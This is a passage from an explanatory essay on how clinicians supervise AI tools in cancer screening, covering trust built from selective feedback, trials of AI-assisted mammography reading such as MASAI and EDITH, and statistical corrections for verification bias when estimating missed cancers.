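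Psychologists have studied this kind of selective feedback since the 1970s, often using the example of an employer who sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how those she rejected would have done. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that people performed no worse after learning from selective and biased feedback, although we might expect them to learn less than people who see every outcome.

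Their explanation is that when people don't see an outcome, they fill it in from what they know about the task, which Elwin and colleagues call constructivist coding. Three later experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support this account. Using a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember, the experiments suggested that people remember an unverified case as having had whatever outcome seemed most likely. Full feedback may still have an advantage, since it produced the best performance in another experiment, although the difference was small after 300 practice cases.

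This is the strongest evidence against the worry that supervisors must see all outcomes. In the basic version of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the supervisor loses trust in a better machine because she treats cases without a biopsy as uninformative. If real supervisors remember unbiopsied patients as healthy, they may avoid this loss of trust without formal review.

In the running example, this could work well at 1% prevalence. Suppose the supervisor follows the better machine and counts every woman it passes as a correct all-clear. Among 1,000 women, the biopsies lower her log-odds that the machine is the better one by about 66, as before, but the 892 women it passes now raise them by about 105. The net rise is 38.7, almost the same as the 37.5 she would get if she knew everyone's true condition. With the worse machine, her log-odds fall by 41.8, compared with 45.5 if she knew everyone's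 true condition. She reaches the right conclusion about either machine because she is right about nearly every woman she assumes is healthy.

The same habit can entrench a mistake when the disease is common. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 50%, the supervisor follows the worse machine, which passes 55 of 100 patients, including 15 who have the disease. Her log-odds rise by 1.9 if she ignores the people it passes, and by 8.3 if she assumes they are all healthy. They would fall by 9.9 if she knew which of them had the disease. She assumes these people are healthy because she trusts the machine, and then counts them as evidence that it deserves her trust.

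Filling in outcomes can also hide a machine's weakness when the disease is rare. Suppose two machines both have a specificity of 90%, but one finds 90% of cancers and the other only 50%. The supervisor follows the less sensitive one, which finds five of the ten cancers among 1,000 women. If she knew all the outcomes, her log-odds that it is the more sensitive machine would fall by 5.1. If she remembers the five missed women as healthy, they rise by 2.9 instead. Constructivist coding can therefore keep a good machine from being judged only on its false alarms, but it can't reveal missed cancers.

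The laboratory results also may not fully apply to machine advice, because the people in these experiments were learning to make decisions themselves, not judging an adviser. A supervisor might remember that a woman was healthy but forget that the machine had cleared her, and so give the machine no credit.

Wrong assumptions about a task can be hard to correct even when people see the outcomes. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) studied base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Most people in their main experiment began with this error, learned slowly, and had not fully corrected it after 200 rounds of feedback. A clinician who made the same error would expect too many of the machine's flags to be cancers, and might blame the machine for false alarms that are normal when cancer is rare.

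No published experiment appears to have compared full with selective feedback among clinicians supervising a machine. Researchers could run one with stored images from patients whose outcomes are known. One group of clinicians would learn the outcome of every case, a second would learn the outcomes of only the cases they chose to biopsy, and a third would learn those plus the outcomes of a random sample of the others. All three groups would then read new cases with the same machine.

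The results would depend heavily on the share of cases that are cancers. About 31% of the scans in Chen's first study showed cancer, and researchers often use a high share so that a short test includes enough cancers. With the machines in the running example, a supervisor can learn the truth from biopsied cases alone when prevalence is between 23.5% and 44.1%. An experiment in that range might show no harm from selective feedback, even if the same feedback would cause lasting distrust at 1% prevalence. But at 1%, a clinician would have to read about 100 cases to see one cancer.

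## Letting the machine choose which cases a human reads

Screening radiologists face the same low prevalence every day. Selective reading is meant to shift their effort to the cases where it matters, and there is good evidence that a machine can identify those cases. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Among the first 40,000 women in the trial's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with the top score. Three quarters of the women had scores of 7 or lower, and among them radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found.

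In ordinary double reading, radiologists give both groups the same attention. This takes a lot of their time when breast radiologists are scarce, and it also does some harm by recalling women who don't have cancer. Radiologists recalled 259 of the women with scores of 7 or lower, and 253 of them turned out not to have cancer.

### Four ways to share the reading

In risk-based double reading, the machine scores every mammogram before a human sees it. One radiologist reads the mammograms below a chosen score, and two read those above it.

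When the machine replaces one of the two readers, it assesses every mammogram and so does a radiologist. If neither flags a mammogram, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, radiologists decide at a consensus meeting whether to recall her.

With automatic clearance, the machine gives the all-clear to everyone who scores below a chosen threshold, and no human looks at their images. Radiologists read the rest as usual.

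A safety net operates after the human reading. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the machine scores it as high risk, the machine alerts the radiologist, who looks again or sends the case to consensus review.

Automatic clearance can save the most work, because it is the only one of the four approaches that leaves some images unread. A safety net saves no work by itself. Programmes can combine the approaches, as the German one described below did.

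### Fewer readings and more cancers in MASAI

The MASAI trial tested risk-based double reading on about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). After each woman's X-ray, a computer assigned her at random to ordinary double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that the AI gave a risk score of 10 (7.2% of the total), and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

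The radiologists could see the score from the start. The machine also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-year follow-up of the women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

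| | AI group | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial is the best evidence for selective reading in any medical field covered here, because it was randomised, took place in ordinary screening and included nearly everyone who came.

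The result for interval cancers is reassuring but less decisive. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, and the data narrowly rule out anything larger. The data don't establish that interval cancers fell, and Gommers and colleagues point out in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show superiority.

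Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. These figures come from the numbers in the table:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The calculation counts only cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, 420 in the AI group and 355 in the ordinary group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, and chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. So perhaps 65 women in the ordinary group still had an undiagnosed cancer two years later. If so, the sensitivity of double reading was 62% or lower. Even following everyone for two years can leave many missed cancers uncounted.

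The gap could also arise because some of the extra cancers in the AI group were growing too slowly ever to harm the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, but did find more of intermediate grade. The next screening round should help test this explanation, since cancers that ordinary double reading missed ought to turn up then. In The ASCO Post, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says that researchers still need to study later rounds.

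MASAI also can't isolate the effect of the selective part of the workflow, because the AI group had fewer second readings but its radiologists also saw risk scores and marks. The trial shows that mostly single reading with AI help can do better than double reading without it. Double reading with AI help might have found still more cancers.

#### What the radiologists learned from recalled women

The machine seems to have become more useful as the trial went on. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves about 26,000 later participants, for whom the rates were about 7.2 with AI and 4.6 without it. Chance could explain the change. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the system, and perhaps trusted it more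 because of "reinforcing feedback" from the women they recalled.

That feedback made the machine look more accurate than it was. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the machine placed 490 in the top 1% of risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 (72%) had cancer, and dismissed the other 301 without any test. Those 136 women make up only 28% of the 490.

The Swedish radiologists discarded most of the doubtful flags before anyone could verify them, which the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model does not do when she follows the machine. As a result, the flags the radiologists did verify were usually right, though they may still have held the dismissed ones against the machine. Selective verification can therefore make a machine look better or worse than it is, depending on which flags the supervisor follows up.

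### Replacing a reader or adding an alarm

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, tested replacing one reader with a machine. Two radiologists and the machine each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists did not see the machine's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A high enough risk score sent a woman to consensus even if both radiologists had passed her. Because all three assessed every woman, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

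| Readers | Cancers flagged, out of 269 | Machine's misses caught, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists and the machine | 269 | 23 |
| One radiologist and the machine | 261 | 15 |
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| Machine alone | 246 | 0 |

One radiologist and the machine flagged 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, an increase of 4%. AuntMinnie reports that this combination also produced fewer false positives and that the senior author, Fredrik Strand, believes AI can now replace some radiologists' readings.

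The study supports his view of how well the machine reads, but no radiologist in it worked as the only human reader. A radiologist who knows the other reader is a machine might read more or less carefully, and the study could not measure this effect. The 269 cancers also exclude any that all three readers missed.

The gain was much smaller than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software may explain part of the difference, and that seeing the machine's scores and marks while reading may also have helped MASAI's radiologists.

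*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study that tested a software safety net in everyday practice. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists screened about 463,000 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software labelled clearly normal mammograms as normal, and the safety net raised an alarm when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

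Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). The software raised 3,959 alarms, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 19. That is roughly the level of suspicion at which Dutch radiologists recall a woman, so the second looks seem to have been worthwhile, although the other radiologist would probably have found some of these cancers anyway.

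PRAIM is larger than MASAI but provides weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the screenings read with and without it may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The study also had no data yet on interval cancers.

The German radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms that the machine had labelled normal to consensus review, and these led to 20 cancer diagnoses. With automatic clearance, nobody would have read those mammograms.

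### What the British trial can settle

EDITH, a trial in the British screening programme, will compare two of these workflows with ordinary double reading by humans. According to the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, AI replaces the second reader in one workflow and sorts the mammograms by risk in the other. The trial assigns each clinic day to one group, so every woman who attends that day gets the same kind of reading unless she opts out.

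University of Warwick's *EDITH* gives the trial's target as 660,000 women at 30 centres. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems were expected to be in use from April 2025, but the first area, Cambridgeshire, did not begin until November 2026. 张 (2026), in the Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, notes that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. The health service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the present system.

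EDITH is large enough that it should give a much clearer answer on interval cancers than MASAI did. If its three groups are equal, each will have 220,000 women and, at the English rate of 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about 660 interval cancers. That is enough to measure the ratio between two groups to within about 11%, compared with about a third in MASAI. Assigning women by clinic day makes EDITH's estimate slightly less precise.

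The trial can also show whether the benefits extend beyond one Swedish region, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Its estimates for each system will be less precise, however. If all five systems are used equally in both AI groups, each combination of system and workflow will cover about 44,000 women, fewer than MASAI's AI group.

The answer will take a long time, because English women wait three years between screens. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives a recruitment period of three years, so a full count of interval cancers can't be ready before about the end of 2032. By then, the manufacturers will probably have replaced the software the trial tested. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the trial will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

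EDITH can't settle whether a machine should clear women alone, because it keeps a human reader for everyone.

### Clearing people without a human reader

MASAI also kept a human reader for everyone, but its early results strongly support automatic clearance. If the machine had cleared all the women with scores of 7 or lower, radiologists would have done about 16,000 readings for the first 40,000 women instead of about 46,000. Ordinary double reading took about 83,000 readings for a group of the same size.

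If radiologists had not read the low-risk mammograms, they would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers found at screening, but up to 253 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, or 42 for each missed cancer. The Dutch recall threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 19 to 32 false recalls. On these figures, leaving the low-risk mammograms unread would have been slightly better for patients, even without counting the radiologists' time saved.

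The comparison has weak points, though. With only six cancers, chance alone could reverse the result. Some women came back because they had reported symptoms, and a clinic would recall them whatever the machine's score. The radiologists also knew that these mammograms had low scores, which may have made them less suspicious. Without that information, they might have found more than six cancers.

Chae discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations with similar results. The researchers worked out what would have happened if radiologists had read only the high-risk ones. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had actually found. The study used old examinations, so no woman went without a human reader.

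Some skin cancer services in Britain already use software to select which lesions a dermatologist reviews. After a family doctor urgently refers a patient with a suspicious mole, a member of staff photographs it through a magnifying lens. Software called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, then sorts the lesion by its likely diagnosis. At first, a dermatologist checked the lesions that DERM classed as benign. Some services have since dropped that check, so a patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the picture.

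The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM in 2025. Services may use it while they and the company collect more evidence over three years. NICE noted in particular the limited evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin.

The dermatologist's second opinion was the only routine step at which somebody could notice a wrong all-clear before the patient went home. Without it, the mistake is found only if the patient returns or somebody follows up with them.

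### The economic case for automating confident decisions

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) makes a general argument for selective automation. Two of the three economists who wrote it also worked on the chest X-ray experiment described earlier. The paper tests its ideas on fact-checking, with members of the public judging whether statements were true.

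Suppose the machine gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and that its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing *x*. The designer should automate a decision when

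max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

Suppose a machine is right in 97% of the cases where its confidence is 97%. If people who see that figure sometimes overrule the machine and end up right only 90% of the time, asking them to review these cases makes the results less accurate. When the machine's confidence is only 55%, a person who examines the case might be right 70% of the time, so it makes sense to ask for a review.

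Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* in one experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five designs, and tested those designs in another. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design automated the cases where the machine was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the machine's assessment. Hiding the assessment from those people made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from people and machines working on the same case.

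When people had to decide every case, seeing the machine's assessment did help. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. People gave the machine too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, whereas the explanation from the chest X-ray experiment was too little confidence in the machine.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best design would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the machine decide everything.

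#### Applying the argument to screening

Screening needs a measure of success other than the number of correct answers. In the running example, a woman whom the machine flags has an 8.3% chance of cancer, so a rule that only maximised correct answers would clear her automatically. The method can use other goals, and the obvious choice here is to weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies, as the action threshold does. The natural cases to automate are then the women whom the machine passes, who have a 0.1% chance of cancer.

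A clinic would also have trouble measuring *V*. Agarwal and colleagues took their statements from a database that records which ones are true, so they could check every answer. A clinic that verifies only biopsied patients can't tell how often its clinicians are right about the rest, or whether the machine's lowest probabilities, which automation depends on most, are calibrated. The argument for selective automation is strong once a clinic knows how accurate the machine is on low-risk cases, but automating those cases removes one source of that knowledge.

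### When the machine withholds its advice

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that people respond to a given assessment the same way regardless of which other cases the designer automates or what else they see. Many proposals make a similar assumption about selective prediction, in which a machine withholds its unreliable predictions and leaves the decision to the clinician. Researchers often simulate the result by assuming that the clinician then decides exactly as she would without the machine.

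Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each read nine case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for each of three conditions, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

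The results below cover only conditions for which the machine's prediction was unreliable, which nearly always meant wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients without the condition who got treatment | Patients with the condition who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Unreliable prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Unreliable prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

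Hiding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat patients who needed it as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Clinicians who know that a machine has withheld a prediction evidently don't behave like clinicians without a machine. They may take the missing prediction as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that the machine "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention away from the hidden ones.

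The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which favored selective prediction because a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. However, experience with such tools may limit the increase in missed treatment when the machine withholds its prediction. The increase was only 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. The experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

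When the machine serves as a safety net in mammography, a radiologist who passes a mammogram and gets no alarm may feel surer than she should. In risk-based double reading, a radiologist who is the only reader knows before she starts that the machine scored the mammogram as low risk. MASAI's designers wanted this knowledge to influence her, since they expected it to reduce false alarms among low-risk women. It could also make her overlook more of the cancers that the machine has scored too low.

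Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on all eight. Others received none on two decisions chosen at random, and were told in the instructions that the AI gave advice only when it was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and nobody learned whether their choices were right.

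Among people who considered themselves financial experts, 53.3% switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions if they had a selective adviser, which sometimes gave no recommendation, compared with 38.2% if their adviser always gave one. Among the rest, 68.1% switched with the selective adviser and 73.4% with the constant one, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-described experts also found the selective adviser less tiring to deal with.

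The finding could matter to clinicians who supervise machines, because they are experts and rarely see outcomes. But the adviser's recommendations were always good, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would also accept more bad advice. The comparison is also flawed, because when the selective adviser would have been silent, the other adviser recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. Some self-described experts may have grown tired of these pointless corrections.

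### What supervisors can see of the machine's errors

In all four workflows, radiologists look at the machine's high-risk cases, so they get some idea of its false alarms. The workflows differ much more in what they reveal when the machine gives a low score to a woman with cancer.

| Workflow | Who reads her mammogram | How the miss can come to light at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based double reading | One radiologist, who may know the score is low | The radiologist recalls her |
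| Machine replaces a reader | One radiologist | The radiologist flags her and consensus agrees |
| Automatic clearance | Nobody | It can't, unless she reports symptoms |
| Safety net | The usual reader or readers | A reader recalls her |

Keeping a human reader helps less than the table suggests, because cancers that the machine passes and a radiologist catches are rare. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist caught 15 of them among 55,581 women. At a centre that screens 10,000 women a year, a radiologist would catch about 3 a year. If the machine's misses doubled, she would catch about 5, but she would catch 5 or more in about one year in seven even if the machine had not changed. These figures assume she reads as well as the Swedish radiologists, who did not know the machine's results. The experienced British readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment caught far fewer of the machine's misses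 when they could see its output.

A clinic could instead watch its overall results, which would reveal some changes quickly. If the machine in the running example fell from 90% to 88% specificity, it would flag 12.8% of women instead of 10.8%, and the clinic could notice after about 2,000 women. But if the machine's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, the share of women it flags would fall only from 10.80% to 10.75%.

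If the clinic followed the machine, the number of cancers found would also fall, from 90 to 85 per 10,000 women. But chance changes that number by 9 or 10 from one group of 10,000 to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard, the clinic would need to screen about 280,000 women, which would take 28 years. It would also have to assume that the prevalence had stayed the same throughout.

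Good trial results don't show that a clinic's own supervisors could detect a later decline. MASAI could measure the effect of its workflow because tens of thousands of similar women had ordinary double reading at the same time. A clinic that adopts the workflow for everyone has no such comparison group. MASAI also didn't test whether its 16 radiologists would notice a fault, since the trial used one version of the software throughout.

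A new version of a model can get better at detecting some cancers without getting better at detecting others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. In a workflow like MASAI's, the update would send more of the easily detected cancers to two readers, but more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would still get only one reader. A supervisor who saw the top scores become more reliable could easily assume that the system had also become better at finding the cancers that people miss.

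Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, and Lång calls the bar for starting "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. EDITH's designers apparently expect monitoring to take more work, since one of the trial's aims, according to ISRCTN, is to develop a way of monitoring the machines after a national rollout.

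## Estimating errors among people who were not biopsied

A clinic can estimate how many cancers a machine misses if the clinic knows whether some of the people the machine cleared had cancer, and if those people are typical of the rest. Begg and Greenes published the standard method, a correction for verification bias, in 1983.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

The clinic starts with the people who had a biopsy. It works out what share of the flagged ones had cancer, does the same for the ones the machine passed, and assumes that each share holds for everybody in that group. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a formula for sensitivity that amounts to

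corrected sensitivity = (*F* × *f*) / (*F* × *f* + *P* × *g*)

where *F* and *P* are the numbers of people the machine flagged and passed, *f* is the share of verified flagged people who had the disease, and *g* is the same share among the verified people it passed.

In the running example, the clinic biopsies all 1,080 flagged people and finds 90 cancers. Suppose it also biopsies a random 20% of the 8,920 people the machine passed, which is 1,784 people, and finds 2 more. Among the people biopsied, the machine flagged 90 of 92 cancers, a sensitivity of 98%. But the sample covers only one in five of the people the machine passed, so the 2 cancers imply 10 in that whole group. The corrected sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, which is the true figure. The same correction raises specificity from 64% to 90%, also the true figure.

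The correction can reverse the conclusion about a real test. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, re-analysed an old study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those 88, the test had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 80%. After correction, these were 29% and 97%. All six correction methods they tried, including two of their own, gave a sensitivity of 28% or 29%. The change is often smaller. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a test in which doctors draw cells from the breast through a thin needle. Correction lowered that test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

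### How many people an audit needs

Finding exactly 2 missed cancers in the 20% sample was lucky. If the machine has missed 10 cancers in all, chance determines how many of them are in the sample, and the corrected sensitivity varies accordingly:

| Missed cancers in the sample | Chance of this result | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 86% |
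| 4 | 9% | 82% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 78% or less |

So even after 1,784 extra biopsies, the clinic could easily conclude that the machine finds 95% of cancers, or 82%.

Smaller audits often find nothing at all. If a clinic samples a share *s* of the people the machine passed, and *m* of them have cancer, the chance of finding at least one cancer is about

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If 10 cancers were missed, a 5% sample (446 people) has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the clinic needs to sample about 26%, or 2,300 people.

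An audit that finds no cancers is also weak evidence that the machine misses none. If the machine had missed 58 cancers, its sensitivity would be only 61%, but a 5% sample would still include none of them one time in twenty.

Cronin and Vickers describe this problem in a study of a test for cervical disease, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. None of the examined women with a negative test had the disease, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%. If one had, it would have been 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 missed cases among the verified patients, and adding or removing seven or eight would have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only about three percentage points.

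The number of missed cases in the sample therefore matters much more than the size of the study. In one of Cronin and Vickers's simulations, 5,000 people took a test, 10% had the disease, and doctors verified 10% of everyone tested, mostly those with high scores. The corrected estimate of the test's accuracy was about as uncertain as one from a study of 100 people who were all verified.

Clinics can include more missed cancers in their sample by pooling their audits. If ten clinics like the one in the example each sampled 5% of the people the machine passed, they would expect to find 5 of the 100 cancers missed across all ten. If they found exactly 5, the 95% interval for the machine's sensitivity would run from about 79% to 97%. That interval is narrow enough to detect a very bad machine but too wide to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

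A clinic can also check a larger share of the people whose scores were just below the machine's cut-off, where missed cancers are probably more common. Suppose 7 of the 10 missed cancers are in the highest-scoring tenth of the people the machine passed, and the clinic can check 892 people. If it picks them at random from everyone who was passed, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one cancer. If it checks half of the highest-scoring tenth and picks the rest of the 892 from the others, the chance is 99%.

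The clinic then has to count each cancer from the high-scoring tenth as two and each cancer from the others as 18. Because of the large weight on the second group, the typical error in the estimated total falls only modestly, from 9.5 cancers to 7.6. Sampling more heavily near the cut-off is a good way to find cancers the machine missed, but it is less helpful for measuring the miss rate.

### When doctors chose whom to biopsy

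Most clinics biopsy people the machine cleared only when a doctor was worried about them, not at random. With such a sample, the correction can make the error estimate less accurate.

Suppose that doctors in the running example feel a lump in 200 of the people the machine passed, biopsy them, and find 5 of the 10 missed cancers, a rate of 2.5%. If the clinic applies that rate to all 8,920 people the machine passed, it will estimate that the machine missed 223 cancers and has a sensitivity of 29%. The uncorrected estimate of 95% is much closer to the true 90%.

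The 29% for diaphanography may be too low for the same reason. The published percentages imply that it is based on 7 cancers among only 51 women whom doctors biopsied despite a negative test, presumably because they had other reasons to suspect cancer.

If the clinic recorded who had a lump, it can analyze those people separately and avoid the absurd estimate. But it still has no biopsies from the 8,720 people without a lump, so it can't tell how many of them have cancer. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of Begg and Greenes's method for studies in which the choice of whom to verify depended on the results of three screening tests.

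Multiple imputation is a more flexible method. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) compares it to a clinician's reasoning. A computer fills in each missing biopsy result with a plausible value, based on everything in the patient's record and the results of similar patients. It does this many times, and the differences between the completed versions show how uncertain the estimate is.

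All these methods assume that the records include whatever influenced the choice of patients. As de Groot and colleagues point out, nobody can test this with the data at hand, because the test would need the missing information. But a statistician can calculate how much the estimate depends on the assumption. In the lump example, the machine's sensitivity is 29% if cancer is as common among the unverified people as among the verified ones, 77% if it is a tenth as common and 91% if it is a fiftieth as common. Without outside information, the clinic can't choose between these figures.

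Unrecorded reasons also distort the positive predictive value, as happened in MASAI when radiologists followed up only the flags that convinced them.

### Men with normal PSA results

Prostate screening is one of the few cases where a statistical correction can be compared with biopsies of men whose screening results were normal. The screening test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. For many years doctors recommended biopsies mainly to men with PSA levels above 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they knew little about cancer in men below that level.

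In 2003 Punglia and colleagues corrected for missing biopsies in an American screening study in which 705 of 6,691 men had one. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For men under 60, the corrected value was 0.86.

Cronin and Vickers worked back from the published graphs and found that this figure depended on the study finding no cancer among the roughly 2,300 men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. It presumably found none because very few of them had a biopsy. One cancer in that group would have lowered the area under the curve to 0.78.

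The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial showed how many cancers there could be among men who are not biopsied. According to *Beyond PSA*, the trial enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or over with a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal physical examination, and tested them every year. After seven years, the trial's doctors recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

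*Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports that about 15% of the men with a PSA below 4.0 and a normal examination had cancer, and that no PSA level was low enough to rule it out. The area under the curve was 0.68. Using the trial's data, Cronin and Vickers estimate that the test missed cancer in well over 100 men with a PSA below 0.9, compared with Punglia's figure of zero.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.68 probably exaggerates the error in the correction. The men in the trial were older than the men under 60 in Punglia's study, and all of them had started with a low PSA, which made it harder for the test to distinguish men with cancer from men without it. But the number of missed cancers is hard to discount.

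Even these biopsies missed some cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* describes research on cadavers in which a biopsy with 12 needle samples found only 36–53% of all prostate cancers, depending on where the samples came from, but 80–85% of those that were large or likely to matter.

Some cancers are so small and slow-growing that missing them does no harm, and a thorough search will find many of these. In the Prevention Trial, PSA was better at identifying men with more aggressive cancers, with an area under the curve of 0.75. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance which cancers count as misses. If they count every cancer a biopsy can find, they will record errors where the machine passed people who were never in danger.

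Doctors could run this trial because a prostate biopsy takes samples from across a small gland and, unlike a breast biopsy, doesn't need a visible target. De Groot and colleagues note that for many cancers doctors can't check a negative result by biopsy because there is no lesion to sample. The random biopsies in the running example therefore help to illustrate the arithmetic, but a real breast clinic would need another way to find out whether the women the machine passed had cancer.

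### Registries, second readings and later screens

The cheapest way to estimate these errors is to wait for cancers to appear. A cancer registry collects the diagnoses made in a region, wherever the patient was treated. The screening programme matches everyone it screened against the registry, picks out those who were diagnosed after an all-clear, and looks up the risk score the machine gave them at screening. This covers people the clinic would otherwise lose track of, and no patient needs an extra test.

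Counting cancers diagnosed after screening is slow, though. Gommers and colleagues counted those diagnosed before the next screen, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen, so they could not complete the count until two years after screening. Because some American registries add a further delay, a clinic might wait five years before it could fully evaluate a machine.

The count also includes some cancers that were not there at the time of the all-clear and leaves out some that were there but have not yet appeared. At the English rate of 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about 27 of the 8,920 women passed in the running example would receive a diagnosis before their next screen. The clinic would estimate the machine's sensitivity at 77% if it treated all 27 as misses, and at 94% if it counted only the fifth or so that English specialists class as false negatives. The true figure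 in the example is 90%, but the clinic could not tell from the registry which estimate is closer.

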